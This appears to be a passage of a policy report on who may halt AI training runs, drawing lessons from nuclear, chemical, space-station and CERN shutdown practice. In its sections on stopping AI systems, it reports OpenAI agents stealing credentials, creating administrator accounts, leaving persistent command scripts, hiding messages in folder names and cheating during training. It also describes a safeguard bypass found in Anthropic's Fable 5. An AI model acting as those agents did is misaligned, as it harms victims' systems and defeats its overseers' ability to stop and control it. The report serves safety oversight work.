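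A longer halt is harder to justify. Suppose a halt would avoid $1 billion in damage, the level at which California's SB 53 treats a risk as catastrophic. If the halt costs $1.7 million an hour, the break-even probabilities of that damage are as follows.

| Length of halt | Cost | Probability of danger needed |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | $1.7 million | 0.17% |
| One day | $41 million | 4% |
| Two weeks | $575 million | 58% |

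An 8% chance of danger justifies a halt of up to two days, but not two weeks. The staff can use the first hour to investigate. If they show that the alert was false, the run can resume. If the second monitor in the earlier example confirms the alert, the probability of danger rises to 89%, which is enough to justify a two-week halt.

The table probably overstates the cost of the longest halt, because a company can use the chips for other work. While OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold, the company did smaller training runs and evaluations to gather evidence about the model's behaviour. The main harm from a long halt may be that the company falls behind competitors.

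Companies can judge the cost of a halt very differently, as OpenAI's two-week pause showed. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that, days earlier, Anthropic had argued that it didn't need to pause work on its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but expected its length and strength to depend partly on market pressure. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that a slowdown should last until a lab meets a safety standard, not for a fixed period. Nobody knows the cost of an open-ended halt when it begins, which is another reason to leave such decisions to senior leaders.

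Companies also have a reason to set the threshold too high. The developer pays for the whole halt, but much of the damage from an accident would fall on other people. If a company expected to bear only a tenth of a $1 billion loss, it would halt for a day only if the chance of danger reached 41%, instead of the 4% that would apply if it bore the whole loss. Governments that own a joint lab would have more reason to count harm to their citizens, though they might still ignore harm to other countries.

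An hour's halt avoids a loss only if the staff use it to find and remove a danger. Without a warning sign to investigate, they would restart the run with the same risk as before. The formula leaves this out, which matters when the possible loss is enormous. If an accident could cost $1 trillion, the break-even probability for a one-hour halt would be about 2 in a million. The risk in an ordinary shift, 1 in 1,000 in the example, is far higher, so the formula would seem to require a halt in every shift. If that everyday risk is too high, the lab's leaders or governments, rather than the engineer on shift, have to decide whether the run should happen at all.

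### What if 200 people can halt the run?

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse groups in which any member can act alone in a way that affects everyone. All the members want what is best for the group, but some overestimate the benefits of acting. The action goes ahead if the most optimistic member favours it, even if everyone else is right to oppose it. The group therefore acts more often than it should.

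*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with the "winner's curse" at auctions. The highest bidder has often paid too much, because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Suppose 200 people at a lab can each halt a run, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of doing so needlessly in any week. The chance that nobody does is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. A needless halt therefore occurs in about 18% of weeks, even though each person makes such a mistake only about once in 20 years.

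If a halt required two people, a false halt would happen only if at least two of the 200 made the same mistake in the same week. The chance of that is about 1.7% if their mistakes are independent. But a misleading graph could alarm ten people at once, so the rule might prevent fewer false halts than this calculation suggests.

Requiring a second signature can also prevent or delay a halt that the lab needs. If two engineers on a shift each have a 90% chance of recognising a real danger, and their judgements are independent, both will recognise it only 81% of the time. Requiring both to sign therefore raises the chance of a missed halt from 10% to 19%. On a night shift, one of them may also be asleep, which could delay the halt.

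For short halts, the second signature probably isn't worth requiring. With 200 people, the lab should expect about ten needless halts a year. If each lasts an hour, together they cost about $18 million at the SpaceX price and take up 0.12% of the year. A lab could let one person stop the run for an hour and require a second person to agree to any extension.

These figures cover honest mistakes, so they would not apply if a member state told its staff to halt runs to slow down its partners.

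Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in such situations should give more weight to what the rest of the group thinks. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* replies that acting alone has often been beneficial, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that people can avoid much of the problem by reasoning properly about one another's judgement. For example, an engineer might ask why 199 colleagues haven't halted the run, and conclude that she is probably mistaken.

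An engineer can treat her colleagues' inaction as a sign that a run is safe only if they have seen the same evidence and would have acted on it. At the Richmond refinery, worried workers left the decision to others, so their inaction was poor evidence that the unit was safe. If the engineer is the only person watching the run, she learns nothing from the fact that nobody else has stopped it.

The unilateralist's curse is a stronger argument against letting many people restart a run or release a model than against letting many people halt a run. If any of 200 people could end a halt, the least worried person would decide when it ended. A mistaken restart or release is also harder to undo than a needless halt, so it makes sense for many people to have halt authority and few to have restart authority.

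### Does counting scrams discourage them?

US nuclear operators have the authority to scram, but the NRC tracks each plant's unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of reactor operation (about 80% of a year) as one of its main performance indicators. A plant that exceeds 3 gets extra attention from the regulator. The count includes manual scrams, and some people in the industry have feared that operators might hesitate to scram because it would hurt the plant's record.

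The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry safety body, had earlier warned the NRC that emphasizing figures such as unplanned scrams could lead operators into unsafe practices. In March 2000, about three weeks before a new oversight system was due to start, the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, asked the agency not to count manual scrams. Industry representatives told the NRC that counting them could send operators and managers the wrong message.

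The five commissioners kept manual scrams in the count but asked for further review. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2000) gives their reasons. The chairman, Richard Meserve, noted that plant owners and others had discussed the indicator at length while the NRC was developing it, and had not thought it would discourage operators from scramming. Commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield had raised the question a year earlier, when representatives of the NRC staff, the NEI and the Union of Concerned Scientists all agreed that manual and automatic scrams were equivalent in risk. The industry's late objection surprised him. Commissioner Nils Diaz was more sympathetic. He warned that merely counting operators' safety actions could restrict them, and wanted the agency to examine what had caused each manual scram.

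The NRC then spent six months testing an industry proposal to count "unplanned reactor shutdowns" instead. NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summary 2002-04* (2002) reports that the participating plants recorded the same eight scrams under both definitions. But when staff reviewed all 92 scrams in 2000, they found 13 that the new indicator would probably have missed. The agency kept the old indicator, concluding that the replacement would not remove the supposed incentive to avoid a manual scram.

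The trial could not show whether that incentive affected anyone, because it compared what plants reported, not how operators made decisions. The incentive is probably weak at most plants, since the roughly 100 US reactors averaged less than one scram each in 2000. A reactor that runs for 8,000 hours in a year would score 2.6 with three scrams, and a fourth would raise its score to 3.5, above the limit. The pressure to avoid another scram is therefore greatest at a plant that has already had three, where the operators may have the most reason to be cautious.

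The industry has since used the full count to argue against a separate indicator for scrams with complications. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, Riti (2026) asked the NRC in April 2026, on the NEI's behalf, to drop that indicator, partly because the main one already counts every unplanned scram, manual and automatic.

Recent NRC reforms may weaken the incentive to avoid scrams in one way and strengthen it in another. Early in 2026 the agency decided that several low-to-moderate problems would no longer add up to move a plant into a stricter category of oversight, as Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains. One more scram therefore matters less for a plant that already has another problem on its record. But the NRC also cut the resources for its safety inspections by about 38%, which could give numerical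 indicators more influence.

A joint lab would need to count halts to learn from them, and the nuclear dispute suggests counting automatic and manual ones together. If only manual halts counted against a team, engineers would have a reason to wait for the automatic system. If only automatic halts counted, they could protect their record by stopping a run just before the system did. The lab should also avoid rewarding low totals, because a low count can be a sign that workers don't trust their managers, as it apparently was at Ford's truck plant.

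## Is an AI system safe once it has been stopped?

Stopping an AI system ends its activity but not always the danger. On July 19, 2026, when OpenAI's staff began stopping the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack, accounts and credentials that the agents had acquired still worked. Ten days later, OpenAI found and shut down another copy of the research model's family. A badly planned stop can also cause harm, as engineers have learned from reactors and chemical plants.

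### Heat after a scram

A scram ends the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive atoms left by splitting uranium keep producing heat as they decay, regardless of the control rods' position. This decay heat is up to about 6% of the reactor's licensed power immediately after shutdown, according to the National Academies' *Background on Japanese and U.S. Nuclear Plants*. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* gives roughly 7%, falling to about 2% within an hour and 1% within a day.

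A large power reactor produces about 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power and still produces about 200 megawatts just after a scram. A day later it produces 30 megawatts, enough to boil away about 40 tonnes of water an hour. The fuel needs cooling most urgently in the first few days, but it needs some cooling for years.

At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, cooling failed even though the scram had worked. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake triggered automatic scrams in the three running reactors and cut the plant off from the grid. Diesel generators started within about a minute. The National Research Council reports in *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) that a tsunami arrived about 41 minutes after the earthquake and flooded generators, electrical panels and batteries. The control rooms lost their lights, instruments and controls.

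In *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the IAEA lists three functions that keep a reactor safe: controlling the chain reaction, removing heat and confining radioactive material. The chain reaction stayed under control in all six units. In the three that had been running, operators could no longer remove heat, the fuel melted, and the containment vessels failed. The authorities evacuated everyone within 20 kilometres.

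Units 5 and 6 had been shut down before the earthquake and were producing much less heat, but their fuel still needed cooling. One generator at Unit 6 survived because it was air-cooled and stood above the flood. Workers connected it to Unit 5 as well, and neither core melted.

Halting an AI agent's computation is like controlling a reactor's chain reaction, in that somebody still has to deal with the processes already started.

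### Shutdowns that made things worse

At Fukushima's Unit 1, a safety feature turned off the cooling. The reactor had two isolation condensers, which turn its steam back into water without a pump. Both started automatically after the scram. The operators turned them off because the reactor was cooling too fast, then switched one on and off, as their procedures required.

When the tsunami cut the power, the control logic closed the condensers' valves. That logic was meant to seal off a broken pipe, but a loss of control power also triggered it. The operators couldn't see the valve positions and at first assumed the condensers were working. When some power returned, they found the valves closed and tried to reopen them, almost three hours after the tsunami arrived.

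The designers' choice was sensible for a broken pipe but disastrous when the power failed. OpenAI's Control Room similarly refuses all requests for model output if it fails. That is a good default when the agents are the danger, but some agents do protective work. Hugging Face's security team used its own agents to detect and stop the July attack, according to an OpenAI statement that Perez quotes. A halt that disabled protective agents too would help an attack continue. A lab should therefore decide in advance which monitoring and security systems must keep running during a halt.

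Pressing the shutdown button at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, increased the reactor's power. Each control rod had a section that absorbed neutrons and, below it, a length of graphite, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than water does. The operators had already withdrawn nearly all the rods. As the rods came back down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core before the absorbing sections arrived, so the chain reaction sped up there.

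The rods needed about 18 seconds to insert fully, compared with two or three in a pressurised water reactor, and the reactor exploded within seconds. The reactor was already unstable, so the rods were not the only cause. Soviet engineers had seen the effect in tests at another plant in 1983 but had not corrected the design.

The reactor's scram button was most dangerous in the unusual conditions when operators needed it. An AI lab could make a similar mistake if it tested its shutdown system only on idle or well-behaved agents. The lab should also practise halting hundreds of agents that are busy, hold working credentials and have started programs on other machines.

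### Turning things off in the right order

In many chemical plants, a safe shutdown depends on the order of the steps. Suppose two liquids react in a tank and give off heat. The operators should close the feed first, then keep stirring and cooling until the liquids already in the tank have finished reacting. If they cut the power to everything at once, the cooling stops but the reaction continues.

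Stopping a chemical batch partway through caused one of Europe's best-known industrial disasters. On Saturday, July 10, 1976, workers at a plant near Seveso, Italy, interrupted the batch because the plant was closing for the weekend. They turned off the stirrer and left the hot mixture standing. Several hours later it overheated and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly toxic chemical, over the surrounding area.

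Perez calls this type of stop a "sequenced shutdown" and notes that it requires trained operators. The US process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires written procedures that state when an emergency shutdown is necessary and assign it to qualified operators.

Stopping an AI agent can also leave work half finished. Suppose an agent is replacing the passwords on a company's servers, and an engineer halts it after it has changed half of them but before it has saved the new ones. The staff could be locked out of those servers. The agent's developers could prevent this by having it save each new password before applying it, so that every server would stay usable no matter when the agent was halted.

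The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to a halt "in a safe state". Perez points out that the law doesn't define a safe state. The last checkpoint is a safe state for a language model in pretraining, but for agents with access to other systems, somebody has to work out what counts as safe case by case.

### What OpenAI's agents left behind

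OpenAI's security tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours later. In between, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring. They also created an administrator account. According to OpenAI, responders deleted that account at 00:55 UTC on July 20, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

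The account was one of many things that a halt could not remove.

| What remained | What OpenAI did about it |
|---|---|
| 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | Removed them |
| Six pods (groups of running programs) that agents had started | Terminated them |
| 311 file stores that agents had used to exchange messages | Disabled them |
| Files in an outside account that agents had used for storage | Saved evidence and arranged for their removal |
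| Machines that agents had broken into | Wiped some and began rebuilding the rest of the system |
| Checkpoints of the research model | Moved them to restricted storage and removed the original copies |

Programs that an agent starts can keep running after the agent is stopped. During the attack, agents installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked a file for new commands every five seconds and ran any it found. Halting the agents at OpenAI would have left that script in place until Hugging Face removed it.

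Files can be just as dangerous, because other agents may find them. On July 13, agents stole a key that let them forge administrator credentials for a software service that OpenAI's agents shared. Six days later, agents running a different research model found the key material, along with code for using it, in a part of the service that they could read without logging in. They used it to regain administrator access, which they could have done even if the agents that stole the key were no longer running.

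After stopping an AI system, responders still have to invalidate stolen keys and passwords, including those for other organisations' systems. They also need to save evidence before deleting anything. OpenAI connected its investigation to Hugging Face's because responders had preserved the files from the outside account and found Hugging Face credentials among them. If they had deleted the files, they might have taken longer to warn the victim.

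### Finding every copy

It took OpenAI several attempts to shut down the research model and its relatives:

- **July 20:** OpenAI had blocked all new ExploitGym runs.
- **July 23:** Staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models, and OpenAI locked down the weights.
- **July 25:** OpenAI stopped all training and inference (running a model to produce output) related to the research model and to models derived from it.
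- **July 29:** Staff found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been getting little traffic.

OpenAI does not explain why training and inference were still running two days after staff reported the work shut down. Possibly nobody had a complete list of where the models were running. Researchers copy checkpoints to compare versions, test them or train new models from them, so a large company can easily lose track of a few. A lab that kept a register of every copy and every model derived from it could shut them all down much faster.

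A checkpoint also preserves any bad habits the model has learned. The research model had been in training while agents were using their earlier message board. After OpenAI erased that board, the model's agents began leaving notes in folder names instead.

Restarting from the latest checkpoint would therefore restore the problem. The team could go back to an earlier checkpoint, but it would have to know when the behaviour began. OpenAI found that cheating had increased over the course of training, so there may have been no obvious checkpoint to return to.

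A sufficiently capable system may also act against its own shutdown, so the controls that stop it should not depend on its cooperation.

### When people are using the system

Customers notice immediately when a developer halts a service they are using, though an hour's pause in a training run rarely gets their attention. In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw its two most capable models from everyone within hours.

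Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. The US government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and ordered Anthropic to deny both models to foreign nationals. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that users had lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

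The halt affected far more people than the order required. If Anthropic had already built a reliable way to check users' nationality, it could have kept the service running for Americans. The disruption was less severe because customers could still use Anthropic's other models.

The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Such an order could keep the people who know a model best from working on the fix. A joint lab would be especially vulnerable, because most of its staff would be foreigners to any one member government.

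It is unclear whether the withdrawal made anyone safer. Amazon's researchers had used Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, and that all eight other models Anthropic tested could write the same code. If that is right, the withdrawal did little to hinder attackers but took an unusually capable tool away from the organisations using Mythos 5 for defence.

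Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access itself.

On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1 through Anthropic's own products, with access through other companies' cloud platforms to follow. A new filter blocked the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding, so the incident still affected users after the halt had ended.

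When the filter blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to a less capable model, Opus 4.8. A developer could prepare to redirect every request this way during an emergency. Customers would get worse answers for a while but would still have a service. The developer would need enough computing power to run the substitute model and would have to check that it doesn't have the same fault.

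### What one engineer can safely stop

An engineer can safely halt a pretraining run on her own, because the run can resume from a checkpoint and nobody outside the lab relies on it. She should also be able to halt agents in a test environment immediately, even though they may leave a lot to clean up. Waiting for a complete cleanup plan would give the agents time to create more accounts and steal more credentials, as agents did at OpenAI on July 19.

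Stopping agents that do real work takes more care. If they are attacking something, the engineer should cut them off at once and accept that some tasks will be left unfinished. If the concern is less urgent, she should let them reach a safe stopping point first. A public service that depends on them needs a substitute ready to take over.

| What the engineer wants to stop | Can she safely do it alone? | What the lab should prepare |
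|---|---|---|
| Pretraining run | Yes | Frequent checkpoints |
| Agents in training or evaluation | Yes, at once | A register of copies and credentials, and a team to clean up |
| Agents doing real work | At once if they are causing serious harm, otherwise in a prepared sequence | Safe stopping points, and a list of security systems that must keep running |
| One dangerous use of a public service | Yes, with a tested filter | Another model to handle blocked requests |
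| An entire public service | Only through a prepared sequence | A substitute service and a plan for telling users |

An engineer can keep the authority to halt a training run even if the halt follows a prepared sequence. A refinery operator can order a shutdown alone and then follow a written procedure with the rest of the crew. Likewise, an engineer could start the sequence without asking permission, as long as the lab had rehearsed it and the people responsible for each later step were on call.

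## Who can stop work in existing international projects?

In January 2022, France's nuclear regulator refused to let builders start joining the sections of the reactor vessel at ITER, a fusion reactor that seven members are building. The members had no vote on the decision. On the International Space Station, a flight director on the ground and a commander in orbit can stop most activities, whatever the nationality of the people involved. These powers mostly belong to regulators and senior staff. Employees of an international organisation who stop work on their own judgement usually can't sue in a national court if their employer punishes them.

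### ITER and French law

ITER is under construction in southern France. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. The EU pays 45.6% of the construction cost and the others 9.1% each, according to ITER (2026). France takes part only through the EU, but its regulator can hold up work that all seven members fund.

The French nuclear regulator's power over ITER comes from Article 14 of the treaty that founded the project. As ITER quotes it, the organisation "shall observe applicable laws and regulations of the Host state" on nuclear safety, licensing, radiation protection and occupational safety, among other things. ITER therefore needs the regulator's permission, much as a French power company would. The members agreed to this in 2006, years before they knew which decisions would go against them.

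The regulator, then called ASN, approved ITER's design in 2012 and set several hold points, which are steps that ITER may not take without the regulator's agreement. In *The next step in ITER licensing*, Perrier (2022), ITER's head of safety and quality, explains that the hold point that caused the trouble was welding the first two sectors of the vacuum vessel together in the assembly pit, which ITER considered irreversible. The vessel is the steel chamber in which fusion will take place, and it consists of nine sectors weighing 440 tonnes each.

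ITER asked for permission on February 1, 2021, and ASN had a year to decide. In a letter dated January 25, 2022, ASN (2022) refused. Its main grounds were:

- ITER expected the reactor to produce more neutrons over its life than the design allowed for.
- The maps of radiation levels did not properly account for materials that become radioactive under neutron bombardment, so ITER had not shown that workers would be safe.
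- ITER had not finished designing the radiation shielding.
- ITER was unsure how much radioactive material an accident could release.
- The structural calculations left out recent changes in weight, a severe earthquake, and damage that ITER already knew about. For example, the concrete slab under the reactor had separated from some of its earthquake bearings.
- The first two sectors were slightly the wrong shape, so the planned methods of welding and inspecting the joints might not work.

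Thicker shielding would reduce workers' exposure to radiation but put more weight on the slab, and ASN was not yet satisfied that the slab could carry the load.

Perrier described the letter as a request for further clarifications and hoped to supply the key answers by mid-2022. But ASN had asked for a thorough design review, preferably with outside experts, followed by a complete new application.

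Most work on the site continued. In May 2022 ITER lowered its first module, a sector fitted with magnets and a thermal shield, into the pit. But the cooling pipes on some of the thermal shields had begun to crack, and ITER removed the module 14 months after installing it, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Record performance brings ITER assembly back on track* reports. Removing it would have been much harder if welders had already joined it to its neighbour. The hold point probably wasn't what prevented that welding, because the second module was still months from completion when ASN refused.

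ASN's doubts about the welding were justified. In a presentation at the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026), ITER acknowledged that the misshapen joints made it too difficult to weld the sectors in the pit. ITER has since repaired the edges of most sectors by adding metal and machining it to shape. ITER's *Westinghouse wins major contract for vacuum vessel welding* explains that ITER originally planned to weld the sectors in groups of three, but now plans to start welding only when all nine are in place and clamped together.

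The hold point still applied at the end of 2025, nearly four years after the refusal. ASNR, which replaced ASN that year, reports that ITER still needed ASNR's authorisation to assemble the vessel and planned to apply for it in 2026. ITER had also proposed proving the reactor's safety in stages, because it was struggling to make a conclusive case for the project's whole lifetime. In April 2026, ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026) exempted the vessel from the rules on pressure equipment but did not lift the hold point.

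ITER installed the seventh of the nine modules on November 25 and 26, 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), and expects to install the last two by the middle of 2027. Since ITER no longer plans to weld before then, the hold point is not currently delaying the vessel. No one can say how much of the earlier delay the hold point caused, because the cracked pipes and misshapen sectors would have held up the work anyway.

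The members fund the project but had no say over the hold point. This is a strength if they would have been tempted to continue, but it also makes them depend on the competence and independence of one country's regulator. A regulator that takes a year to examine an application can review an irreversible step before it is taken, but can't respond to an emergency.

### The Space Station's chain of command

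The International Space Station has no host country. Its partners are the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states that act as one partner. Under their 1998 treaty, reproduced in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), each partner keeps jurisdiction and control over the modules it registers and over its own nationals aboard. Without further rules, an astronaut in another partner's module could receive conflicting orders in an emergency.

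The code of conduct for the International Space Station's crew sets up a single chain of command. Under the code, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *International Space Station Crew* (2000), a flight director on the ground is in charge of operations at all times. The commander, who can come from any partner country, leads the whole crew in orbit under the flight director. The commander may use "any reasonable and necessary means" to keep the crew and station safe, and can change the day's schedule for urgent safety work without asking the ground first. Objections to how the commander used this authority go to the flight director afterwards.

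Other crew members have a narrower emergency power. They normally need the flight director's permission to alter or remove equipment, unless someone's immediate safety, or the station's, depends on it. An astronaut could presumably disconnect a smoking device without waiting for an answer from the ground.

A crew member's strongest right concerns medical research on their own body. They can withdraw from an experiment at any time without giving a reason, and the code forbids disciplining them for it. The decision is final, so neither the commander nor the flight director can order the experiment to resume. International rules rarely give an individual an unconditional right to stop something, and this one covers only what others do to that individual.

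The partners also have powers of their own, which the treaty and a memorandum between NASA and the European Space Agency (NASA and ESA, 1998) divide as follows.

| Activity | Who may block or stop it |
|---|---|
| Medical research on a crew member | The crew member, for any reason; also the commander, flight director, crew surgeon or review board, if it endangers the person or the mission |
| Use of a module for purposes that are not peaceful | The partner that provided the module |
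| Use of a module by a company or country outside the partnership | Any partner, by withholding its agreement |
| Conflicting experiments by a partner's own users in its own module | That partner |
| A threat to the station or crew that no procedure covers, when there is no time to reach agreement | NASA, using methods the partners have agreed in advance |

A partner cannot use the rule on peaceful purposes to cut off another partner's supplies. For example, NASA could not deny Japan its share of the station's electricity by calling a Japanese experiment military.

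The last row of the table gives the most useful precedent for a project that several governments run together. The partners normally decide by consensus, but they chose in advance who would decide in an emergency because there might not be enough time to reach one. This was easier for them than it would be for equal partners, because the United States already led the management of the station.

An emergency on the International Space Station on January 14, 2015, showed how work can stop and restart across national lines. Instruments suggested that toxic ammonia was leaking into the American side, so the crew moved to the Russian side and closed the hatches. Controllers in Houston later traced the readings to a faulty computer relay. The crew returned the same day, having lost several hours of work.

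NASA's agreed authority over the space station was less useful on July 29, 2021, when the newly docked Russian module Nauka unexpectedly fired its thrusters and began to turn the station. The flight director in Houston declared an emergency but could not switch the thrusters off. Only Russia could send Nauka commands, through ground stations on its territory, and the next pass over one was more than an hour away. Controllers used other Russian thrusters to counter the rotation, and Nauka's thrusters stopped firing within the hour.

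### CERN's rules and its beam dump

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory on the French-Swiss border, writes its own safety rules. According to a presentation by Goehring-Crinon, it takes the regulations of its host states and the EU into account. By contrast, Article 14 makes French law directly binding on ITER.

CERN's safety policy requires everyone on the site to avoid dangerous situations for themselves and others, so a technician who kept working while a colleague was in obvious danger would violate it. But this duty is vaguer than the US offshore rule because it does not specify who may order others to stop or who may let them resume. The director-general is ultimately responsible for safety (Delille, 2022), and the health and safety unit reports directly to that office. A serious dispute over restarting work would presumably go to the director-general, who is also responsible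 for the laboratory's scientific results.

The rules for CERN's largest machine are much more precise. The Large Hadron Collider sends two beams of protons around a 27-kilometre ring about 11,000 times a second. At its design energy, each beam carries about 360 megajoules, as much energy as 86 kilograms of TNT, and could melt its way through a magnet. No operator could react quickly enough to prevent this, so the machine protects itself:

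1. Thousands of detectors around the ring look for stray protons, failing magnets and other faults.
2. As long as all is well, a permission signal circulates around the ring. Any of the protection systems can interrupt it, and so can an operator in the control room.
3. When the signal stops, 15 fast magnets push the beam out of the ring. They can do this even if one of them fails.
4. The beam travels down a separate tunnel into a graphite block about 8 metres long, which absorbs it.

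The beam is gone within three turns of the ring, or less than 0.3 milliseconds. A broken cable would also trigger the stop, as it would with a reactor's control rods.

Software then checks whether the dump worked as intended. If it finds a fault, it blocks new beams until an operator, or a specialist if the fault is serious, has examined the data and cleared the machine. A check like this after the Salem reactor's scram on February 22, 1983, might have revealed that the automatic trip had failed.

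### Why staff can't usually go to court

Most international organisations are immune from lawsuits in national courts. Governments grant this immunity so that the host country can't use its courts to control an organisation that belongs to all the members. As a result, an employee who loses a job after stopping work generally can't sue for unfair dismissal, and national laws against retaliation are of little use without a court or agency to enforce them.

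Article 14 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* covers safety, and French inspectors can enforce safety law on the site. Article 12 covers immunities, and ITER's own employees normally can't sue the organisation in a French labour court. French law lets workers withdraw from a situation that they reasonably believe poses a grave and imminent danger to them, and forbids employers to punish them for it. A French contractor's employee could enforce that right in court, but an ITER employee doing the same job would have to use the organisation's own procedures. Of the roughly 6,015 people who worked on the site in 2025, only 1,311 were ITER employees.

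The European Court of Human Rights accepted this kind of arrangement in *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Two men had worked for years at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt through outside companies. When their contracts ended, they asked a German labour court to recognise them as the agency's employees, but the agency claimed immunity and the German courts dismissed the case. The human rights court unanimously found that this did not violate their right to a court. An important reason was that they had reasonable alternatives, including the agency's own appeals board. An organisation that offered its staff no independent way to complain would therefore have a weaker case for immunity.

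The main alternative for employees of ITER, CERN and dozens of other organisations is the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO) in Geneva. Employees must normally complete their employer's internal appeal first. A joint board of staff and management often hears this appeal, but the head of the organisation can reject the board's advice. Employees then have 90 days to file a complaint with the tribunal. The tribunal can cancel the employer's decision or award compensation, and its judgments are final.

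The tribunal is independent of the employer, which makes it considerably better than an internal appeal alone. But it reviews decisions long after they are made, and mostly on paper. It also hears complaints only from officials of organisations that have accepted its authority, so a contractor's engineer would usually have to complain elsewhere.

A whistleblower can win a retaliation case in the United Nations' own tribunals and still get little. James Wasserstrom's case is one of the best known. He headed a UN office in Kosovo that oversaw public companies, and in 2007 he reported suspected corruption involving senior UN officials and a planned power plant. The UN mission closed his office, and UN police detained him, searched his home and put up posters barring him from the mission's buildings. The UN's ethics office concluded that this was not retaliation.

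In 2012 the UN Dispute Tribunal ruled that the ethics office had handled Wasserstrom's case badly. He asked for about $3.2 million, and in 2013 the tribunal awarded him $65,000, including $15,000 for legal costs. The next year, seven years into the dispute, he lost on appeal. The UN's appeals tribunal held that the ethics office only made recommendations, which the tribunals had no power to review.

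One case can't show how most complaints end, and the UN has since changed its rules on retaliation. But Wasserstrom was a senior official with a documented report, and a junior engineer who halted an expensive job because of an ambiguous reading would have a harder case to make.

### Staff on loan from a government

Many international projects also employ seconded staff, whom a government or national agency lends for a few years. ITER's treaty allows for both seconded staff and direct employees. Secondment gives a project access to experts who don't want to give up a career at home, but it leaves them dependent on a government that may dislike what they do.

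The case of Vladimir Yakimetz shows how a secondment can affect someone's rights. Yakimetz, a Soviet citizen, worked for the UN in New York on a fixed-term contract, on secondment from his government. In February 1983 he applied for asylum in the United States and resigned from his Soviet post. The UN barred him from its premises and let his contract expire that December, although his supervisor had recommended him for a permanent job. The UN's administrative tribunal rejected his complaint in 1984, partly because his contract rested on a secondment that could not continue without the Soviet government's consent. In 1987 the International Court of Justice let that judgment stand.

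Yakimetz had not stopped any work, but an engineer on secondment could lose a job in much the same way. If the engineer halted a project that the home government wanted to finish quickly, the government could recall the engineer or decline to extend the secondment. The ILO tribunal reviews what the international organisation does, not what a government does to its own official. If the organisation only let the contract run out on the agreed date, the tribunal might have no decision to cancel.

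International civil servants are supposed to be independent of their governments, and the ILO tribunal has defended that principle against a powerful member. In April 2002, at the urging of the United States, the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted by 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to end the term of its director-general, the Brazilian diplomat José Bustani, early. The tribunal ruled in 2003 that the dismissal was unlawful. It awarded him his pay for the rest of his term, €50,000 in damages and €5,000 in costs, but did not reinstate him.

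Astronauts are in a similar position to seconded staff. The commander directs them in orbit, but under the crew code each agency can still apply its own disciplinary rules to the astronauts it sends. The agencies also nominate candidates for each crew, so an agency annoyed with an astronaut for stopping its experiment could leave that astronaut off its next list of nominees without ever issuing a reprimand.

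## How could halt authority work in a joint AI lab?

A joint lab could let any member of its technical staff stop a training run immediately, and give restart authority to a small panel of experts who can decide within two days. The governments would consent to this in the founding treaty, so nobody would have to convene their council to stop a run. Restarting is harder to arrange than stopping. If every restart had to wait for a council that meets quarterly, a single halt could leave a run idle for weeks, and engineers would hesitate to stop a run for that reason.

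### The Hastings-Woodhouse proposal

The most direct proposal for giving AI engineers this power is in Hastings-Woodhouse's 2025 report. She wrote it for a project run by the US government alone, with one president, one legislature and one body of employment law. It works as follows:

1. A member of the technical staff who suspects an extreme and imminent risk contacts a duty officer. The person's rank doesn't matter.
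2. The duty officer halts the training run. Nobody else has to agree.
3. Within the hour, the person who asked for the halt sends a written justification to two internal teams. One checks whether the project follows its own safety rules, and the other estimates how much risk it poses.
4. If the threat seems credible, the case goes to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours. The longer the halt lasts, the more senior the person who must approve it.
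5. The board decides whether training resumes, after the technical team has presented a safety case. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a supermajority for this vote.

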